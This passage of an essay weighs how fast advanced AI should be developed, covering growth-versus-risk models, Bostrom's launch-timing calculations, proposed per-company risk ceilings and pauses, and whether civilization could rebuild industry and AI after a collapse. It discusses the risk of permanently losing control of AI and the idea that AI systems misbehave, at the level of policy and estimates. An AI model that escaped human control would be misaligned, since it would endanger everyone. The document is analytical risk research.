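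Step risks from new experiments behave differently. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes a passage in which Trammell and Aschenbrenner explain that doing the same experiments sooner leaves their total risk unchanged, unless doing more of them at once makes each more dangerous. Suppose it does, so that a year with twice as many experiments is four times as dangerous. If n is the speed of progress compared with the slow path, the total hazard in percentage points might be

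14/n + 7n.

The first term is the state risk, which shrinks as the period gets shorter, and the second is the risk from experiments. In this example, the total risk is lowest, at about 19.8, when progress is 1.4 times as fast as today (n = 1.4). Doubling the speed (n = 2) would leave the total at 21, the same as at today's speed (n = 1). Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high".

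Carl Shulman's main objection, which a commenter repeats under the forum post *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, is that the model treats safety policy as a single decision by the whole world. Real governments compete, so a rich country might be willing to pay for safety and still build a dangerous weapon because it expects its rival to build one. Growiec and Prettner (2025) likewise argue in *The Economics of p(doom)* that risk may not fall as people get richer if they can't coordinate. Thorstad objects that the model ties danger to consumption, whereas the most worrying dangers probably come from new technology, which could kill people even if they were rich enough to clean up every factory.

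The model also supports growth in general more strongly than it supports speeding up AI. Faster progress in medicine, clean energy and disaster protection could shorten the dangerous period without shortening the time for alignment research. If companies rush into new AI experiments before researchers can learn from the previous ones, AI may well be an example of the case in which speed makes each experiment more dangerous.

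### If the people now alive count most

The strongest reason for haste may be ordinary death. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares launching a superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease. He points out that about 170,000 people die every day. He supposes that an aligned superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would give them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Launching now rather than never would lengthen the average life if

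(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

where x is the chance that the launch kills everyone. This holds for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom notes that x could also stand for the expected share of people killed, so a launch certain to kill 96% of people would still lengthen the average life to 56 years. Few people would accept such a launch on everyone's behalf. Bostrom does not propose the result as a policy, and in some later calculations he gives less weight to each extra year of a very long life.

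The choice is also rarely between now and never. Bostrom therefore calculates how long to wait if the risk starts at p₀ and safety work reduces it at a continuous rate r:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)].

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, 1/40, and m₁ is the rate afterwards, 1/1,400. If the formula gives a negative number, people should launch at once. The table gives some results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

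| Yearly fall in AI risk, as a share of what remains | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The recommended wait is longest when safety progress is moderate, because very slow progress gives people little reason to wait and very fast progress makes a short wait sufficient. Some results also change greatly with small changes in assumptions. With a 50% initial risk and 1% yearly safety progress, the advice is to launch superintelligence at once. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the advice is to wait 29 years. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, the advice is again to launch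 at once.

The shorter delays depend on how Bostrom's model spreads deaths over time. Its constant death rate of 2.5% a year gives the right average lifespan but puts too many deaths in the next few years. The 170,000 deaths a day come to about 62 million a year, which is only 0.75% of the world's population. If the initial risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, waiting a year would save about 2% of people from AI. In the model, 2.5% of people would die during that year, and four-fifths of them, or about 2% of the population, would have survived the launch. At the actual death rate, that loss would be only 0.6%, and the best delay would be about ten years instead of eight months.

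Even at the lower rate, ordinary deaths are a much stronger reason to hurry than climate change. The World Health Organization has projected about 250,000 additional deaths a year from climate change between 2030 and 2050, or 0.4% of current annual deaths. For someone who cares mainly about people now alive, the main reason to hurry is deaths from cancer, heart disease and old age.

That case would weaken if people could get better medicine without superintelligence. Bostrom calculates that falling death rates would justify longer delays, and Amodei's hopes for biology suggest that less powerful AI might bring about some of that fall. *Superintelligence 27* adds that people who care only about the living should become more cautious once they have a good chance of very long lives, because they would then have more to lose.

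Bostrom acknowledges that the old, the sick and the poor have more reason to want an early launch than the young and comfortable. But people's opinions needn't follow their ages. In *full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65, finds Bostrom's argument for speed "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom sets aside future generations. If they count, the loss from a year's delay is only a tiny fraction of what humanity could lose in an existential catastrophe, and Binder's rule is the better guide.

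### When a delay would be most useful

Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after AGI exists but before anyone deploys it widely, because researchers could then study the actual system and use it to help with their work. In many of his calculations, the best policy is to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying AGI widely.

A late pause depends on developers being willing to stop when the system is most valuable to them. Near-AGI systems could also make the world more dangerous, which would make a long pause riskier. In Bostrom's calculations, the best pause is shorter if death rates rise at that stage. A government that doubted it could enforce a late pause would have more reason to slow development earlier.

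### What a year of slower AI would cost

In 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed limiting the existential risk that each leading company creates to, for example, 1% a month. In one month, a company at this limit would create ten times the existential risk that Ord estimated for climate change over a century. Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, examines whether such a limit is compatible with a deadline, and reports that Amodei expects slower progress to allow another year or two for safety work.

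Gan starts from the AI Futures Project's judgement that 18 months of development at full speed would carry a 75% risk of permanently losing control of AI. To meet a limit close to 1% a month, safety research would have to make the final system about 57 times less dangerous, which means halving the danger 5.8 times. Gan's central assumption is that each halving takes 2.9 months if a company devotes all its computers to safety, so the work would take about 17 months. Gan allows a delay of one year, so development may take at most 30 months.

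In one policy, the company works only on safety at first, then does the development it would otherwise have done from the start. Its supply of computers keeps growing during the delay, so this development needs a smaller share of them and the rest can be used for more safety research. The risk falls from 75% to 8%, even if safety research is much less productive than Gan's central assumption. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years.

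The other harms of a year's delay are small compared with a 67-point reduction. Even if the yearly risk of existential catastrophe from everything else were 1%, the delay would add only about one point. Another 62 million people, or 0.75% of those alive, would die of ordinary causes. But Gan's figure of 75% is another group's guess, and he says nobody has measured how productive safety research is. If full-speed development carried only a 1% risk, a year's delay could save at most 1% of people from AI, hardly more than the 0.75% who would die during the wait.

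What companies do during a delay matters as much as its length. AI systems already in use are a state risk, because they could cause harm in any month. The AI Futures Project describes one option, a temporary pause in which companies use all their computers to serve customers. In Gan's model, this pause would stop the step risk from new systems for a while, but the state risk would continue and the companies would learn nothing about safety.

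A delay could also backfire. Bostrom warns that a pause might move AI work to less careful countries or into military projects, or cause a recession that makes people more hostile to one another. If chips kept improving during the pause, AI might advance explosively afterward. He also worries that a temporary pause could become permanent, in which case people now alive would never get the medicine they were waiting for.

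Competition limits how long one country can safely wait. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. If the leader alone paused for longer than that, a rival that had done much less safety work could build superintelligence first.

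## Whether advanced AI would still come after a collapse

The two-clock model ends at whichever event comes first, but a collapse might only postpone advanced AI. In the earlier example, AI comes first 87% of the time and collapse the other 13%. If four in five of those collapses only postponed AI, the chance of a collapse preventing it forever would be under 3%.

The length of the delay would depend on what survived. The delays in this table are rough judgements, and the evidence for the last two rows is poor.

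| Collapse | What survives | Delay before AI research resumes |
|---|---|---|
| Regional or economic breakdown | Chip-making knowledge and some industrial countries | Years to decades |
| Global loss of industry | Most people, and many books and machines | Decades to centuries |
| Loss of 99% or more of the population | Scattered groups, libraries and ruins | Centuries to millennia, or forever |

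### When some industrial countries survive

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) points out that every collapse in history has been local, so other societies could carry on where the failed ones left off. Those societies could also help the survivors catch up. The collapse researcher Florian Jehn (2024) notes that China cut the share of its workers in farming from about 80% to 25% in 50 years because it could use technology from countries that had already industrialized. He estimates that the first countries to industrialize took about 500 years.

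In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill argues from history that civilization is resilient. A Happier World, a video channel that summarized his chapter on collapse, gives Hiroshima as an example. The atomic bomb killed about 140,000 people and damaged or destroyed 90% of the buildings, but some trains were running within days and the population recovered within a decade. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of all Europeans, but did little to slow Europe's technological progress. Rome, however, took 1,400 years to regain its peak population.

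Hiroshima had the rest of Japan to help it, and the plague left buildings and tools intact. These examples are good evidence about a regional breakdown, but they don't show what would happen if every industrial country failed at once.

Such a failure might require an enormous disaster. Luisa Rodriguez, who researched collapse for the Forethought Foundation, considered a pandemic that killed half the world's population but left infrastructure undamaged. Most of the experts she interviewed thought it exceedingly unlikely that food, water and power systems would then fail everywhere. Lewis Dartnell, whose book *The Knowledge* explains how survivors could rebuild civilization, is more pessimistic because modern economies depend so heavily on one another.

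### Whether industry would return

People would probably survive even a much worse disaster. Rodriguez imagines 8 million survivors living in 800 separate groups of 10,000. If each group had a 99% chance of dying out, the chance that all of them would die out would be only about 1 in 3,000 (0.99^800). This assumes that the groups' fates are independent, and a worldwide run of failed harvests would make extinction more likely. She thinks the chance of extinction would pass 50% as the number of survivors fell from 80,000 to 8,000.

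Rebuilding industry would be harder than returning to farming. In a separate essay, Rodriguez notes that people invented farming independently in several places after the last ice age, so she expects survivors to farm again within years if the climate allows it. The industrial revolution happened only once. Some historians think Rome or Song dynasty China nearly industrialized earlier, while others think Britain had a rare combination of coal, high wages and a culture of invention.

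She guesses that if history ran again, industry would appear about 10,000 years after farming on average, or 90,000 years if Britain was very lucky to industrialize. She then estimates how much faster survivors of a collapse could industrialize.

| What would be different the second time | Change in speed |
|---|---|
| Fewer natural resources but more leftover machines and materials | 0.5–1.5 times |
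| Knowledge in books | 1.1–2 times |
| Faster population growth | 1.1–3 times |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5–10 times |
| Distrust of technology | 0.9–1 times |

Multiplying the low figures gives about 2.7, and multiplying the high ones gives 90. Dividing the 10,000 years by these gives her best guess of 100 to 3,700 years. Her pessimistic estimate is 1,000 to 33,000 years.

Most of the acceleration comes from institutions, the factor she calls very speculative. Without that factor, the 10,000 years would become about 1,100 to 18,000 years, so the second industrial revolution could take longer than the first. Her ranges are also based on average waits, and an unlucky civilization could wait several times as long.

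Rodriguez puts the odds of recovery at between 97% and 99.99%. She gets these figures by comparing how long recovery would take with the risk of natural extinction, which is probably below 1 in 870,000 a year. The figures are therefore estimates of the chance that no natural disaster wipes people out while they rebuild, assuming that nothing else would stop them from rebuilding.

Rodriguez wrote the essay in 2019 and 2020 and published it as a rough draft, warning that parts are probably wrong and that she has become more worried since writing it. Very few people study the subject, and she may have spent more time on it than anyone else, according to 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*.

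Jehn estimates that going from hunting and gathering to industry would take about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. He allows about 2,000 years for farming to become established, 2,500 for complex states and 500 for industry. If seeds and farmers survived, people could skip the first step, leaving about 3,000 years. Jehn thinks people would probably return to pre-industrial levels if the collapse hadn't ruined the environment, but he is unsure whether they would get any further.

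### Coal, climate and lost skills

Britain industrialized with easily accessible coal, and people have since burned much of the world's supply of it. A Happier World warns that 80 million survivors would struggle to industrialize without such coal. Dartnell also writes that an industrial revolution without coal would be very difficult at best. Rodriguez is less worried because one American surface mine produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice Britain's entire output in 1850. Survivors could also burn charcoal instead of coal.

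If 80 million people survived a collapse and used as much heat per person as Victorian Britain, they would need only about 2% of the world's present forests to supply it with charcoal. Victorian Britain itself could not have replaced its coal this way. An acre of managed woodland yields roughly as much heat each year as a ton of coal, so Britain would have needed about 50 million acres, almost the whole island. For the survivors, transporting the fuel to wherever the metalworkers lived would be harder than finding enough woodland.

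A researcher who later modelled recovery recalls MacAskill estimating about a 95% chance of recovery with coal and 90% without it. If those estimates are right, coal helps, but recovery would still be likely without it. Clover (2022) notes that MacAskill supports cutting emissions partly to leave fossil fuels for survivors, a reason she expects many readers to find absurd or too abstract. Leaving fuel for survivors makes more sense as an extra benefit of policies that governments already have good reasons to adopt.

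Climate change could be a greater obstacle. MacAskill finds it hard to see how even 7–10°C of warming could lead directly to collapse (quoted in Schliesser 2022, *On MacAskill's What We Owe the Future, Part 1*). But Rodriguez's main new worry is that a climate a rich society could survive might still prevent a poor one from recovering. Extreme warming could make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, and temperatures might not return to present levels for hundreds of thousands of years.

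People can also lose skills while examples of the finished work survive. Rodriguez notes that Europeans largely lost the ability to build in concrete for well over a thousand years, although the Pantheon was still standing. In a small population, most students end up slightly less skilled than their teacher, and there are too few exceptional students to make up for the loss. Books would help, though few people learn surgery or welding from a book alone.

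### Recurrent collapse

A civilization that recovered might collapse again. Bostrom calls an endless cycle of collapse and recovery "recurrent collapse" and thinks it is unlikely, because the cause would have to bring down every advanced civilization, however it was organized, without ever killing everyone. He expects any such cycle to end eventually in extinction, a stable civilization or a transformed humanity.

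He also finds it hard to imagine a collapse that people survived but could never recover from. Elsewhere in the essay, he conjectures that if research never effectively stops, people will eventually acquire every important capability that technology can provide. If he is right and superintelligence is possible, a collapse would only delay it unless research ended for good.

Bostrom's argument is weaker if each collapse makes the next recovery harder. Suppose every industrial civilization has an even chance of building advanced AI before it collapses, and the chance of recovering from each collapse is 90%. After the first collapse, the chance that someone will eventually build advanced AI is about 82%. If the chance of recovery is instead 90% after the first collapse, 60% after the second, 30% after the third and zero after that, the chance of advanced AI falls to about 61%. Rodriguez thinks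 there are enough resources for one recovery or perhaps a few, but she is much less sure there are enough for many.

### From windmills to chips

Even after another industrial revolution, survivors would be a long way from AI. Britain's industrial revolution began around 1760, and the transistor was invented about 190 years later, in 1947. OpenAI released the large language model GPT-3 another 73 years after that, in 2020. Survivors would know which inventions had worked, but they would have far fewer people to reproduce them.

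Generating some electricity after a collapse should be fairly easy. During the Bosnian War, civilians made floating generators out of car alternators, and researchers who fitted a traditional windmill with a generator got more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year from it. That would be very useful to a village workshop, but a data centre drawing one gigawatt would need about 175,000 such windmills.

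Precision manufacturing would be harder, but scavenging could save a lot of time. Rodriguez describes a machinist who built a metalworking shop in the 1980s from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap. The first precise metal screw threads took 200 to 300 years of gradual improvement, but survivors who found one good screw could use it to cut others.

Nobody could make a modern chip in a workshop like that. Silicon for chips has to contain less than about one foreign atom in a billion, and a factory puts each wafer through hundreds of steps in nearly dust-free air. ASML's most advanced printing machines have about 100,000 parts. Survivors might manage without those machines, since OpenAI trained GPT-3 on chips printed with older equipment. But that equipment still needed pure chemicals, fine lenses and a worldwide network of suppliers.

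A large population would help pay for all this. A leading chip factory costs about $20 billion. If 80 million people each produced $10,000 a year, one factory would take 2.5% of their annual output, and they would also have to build its suppliers.

To make chips, survivors would also need people with every essential skill, whereas humanity survives if just one group succeeds. Suppose chip-making depends on 20 rare skills, each known to 100 people, and that deaths are random. If 90% of people died, the chance that at least one expert in every skill survived would be about 99.9%. If 99% died, the chance would be about 1 in 9,000. The surviving experts would also have to find each other and train successors before they grew old, while other people grew their food.

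### What books, hardware and model weights would save

Many books would survive. Rodriguez counts 2.6 million libraries in the world, about 80,000 of them in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. The surviving books could preserve germ theory, crop rotation, chemistry and the principles of the transistor. But chip companies keep many of their exact methods secret, and most AI research exists mainly as computer files.

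Surviving computers could be useful for a few decades. Someone with a laptop, a solar panel and a small language model could ask how to purify water or build a kiln, though a wrong answer might be dangerous. Parts would gradually fail, and the survivors couldn't make replacements.

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training. A trillion of them, stored in one byte each, fit on a single disk. But disks often fail within a decade or two, and even good archive tape lasts only about 30 years, so someone would have to keep copying the files. Openly released models would have the best chance of surviving, because copies of their weights already exist on computers all over the world.

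Paper lasts longer but is too bulky. With two printed characters for each byte and 3,000 characters on a page, the trillion weights would fill about 670 million pages. By comparison, after the Second World War, the president of Harvard asked his chief librarian how to preserve civilization's records from atomic war. The librarian drafted a plan to microfilm 500,000 books, or about 250 million pages, but they later abandoned the plan.

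If the weights did survive until people could make good computers again, people could avoid repeating the enormous amount of computation used in training. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word), while running the model takes about two. Very roughly, a computer just fast enough to write ten tokens a second would need 95,000 years to train the same model on 10 trillion tokens. People might therefore be able to run an old AI system long before they could build a new one.

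### Whether a second attempt would go better

A collapse would delay superintelligence, and a delay could make it safer. But McAleese's estimate that risk falls by one percentage point a year assumes that researchers are working on alignment. If a collapse returned people to farming for a thousand years, the delay would help only if some of them still knew about the problem and had time to work on it.

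Survivors might also have learned to be careful. If AI had caused the collapse, they would have an obvious reason to restrict it, but they would learn little about AI from a collapse caused by famine. Even a clear lesson can fade quickly. The First World War led countries to found the League of Nations, but another world war began two decades later. Rodriguez doubts that people would reject technology for centuries, because every group of survivors would have to agree and nobody could enforce a ban worldwide.

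Haydn Belfield, who wrote the chapter on recovery in *How Worlds Collapse* (2023), is more concerned about the politics of the recovered world than about whether it recovers. In a comment on A Happier World's summary, he says that extinction and unrecoverable collapse are both unlikely, though they can't be ruled out, and that the ethical and political systems that dominate afterwards could be much worse than today's. This possibility makes Rodriguez's faster estimates less comforting, because they depend on good institutions surviving. If warlords replaced those institutions, recovery would probably take longer, and whoever controlled the first AI might be more dangerous.

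A second race to superintelligence, after a collapse, might be less close than today's, in which the leading country is only months ahead. If one country industrialized first, as Britain did, it could be decades ahead of its rivals and have time to test its systems carefully. But such a lead would also let a cruel government use AI to rule everyone else.

Stored knowledge could make the development of advanced AI more sudden the second time. The first time, chips and AI methods improved together, so researchers had decades of practice with weak systems. A society that had kept the methods but lost the chips might go from no AI to very capable AI within a few years of rebuilding its chip factories. It might also recover methods for building AI more easily than methods for controlling it. Engineers can see at once whether a program translates a sentence, but they may not discover that a safety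 technique fails until the system is powerful enough to cause harm.

The old dangers would return along with industry. If people lived with nuclear weapons for 200 years before building superintelligence, and the risk of collapse was 0.1% a year, the chance of another collapse during that time would be about 18%.

All these arguments are speculative, because no industrial civilization has ever collapsed worldwide and recovered. They give no reason to welcome a collapse. One that killed 99% of people would kill about 8 billion, and the survivors might never recover or might build a more dangerous AI than we would. Governments could get the useful part of a delay, more years of safety research, by slowing AI development, which would spare the researchers and computers that the research needs.

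People who want to help future survivors could leave instructions for growing food and treating infections, which would be useful after almost any disaster. Leaving model weights would be riskier. An archive that contains them should at least include a plain account of how AI systems have misbehaved and which attempts to control them failed, stored on a medium that lasts as long as the weights.
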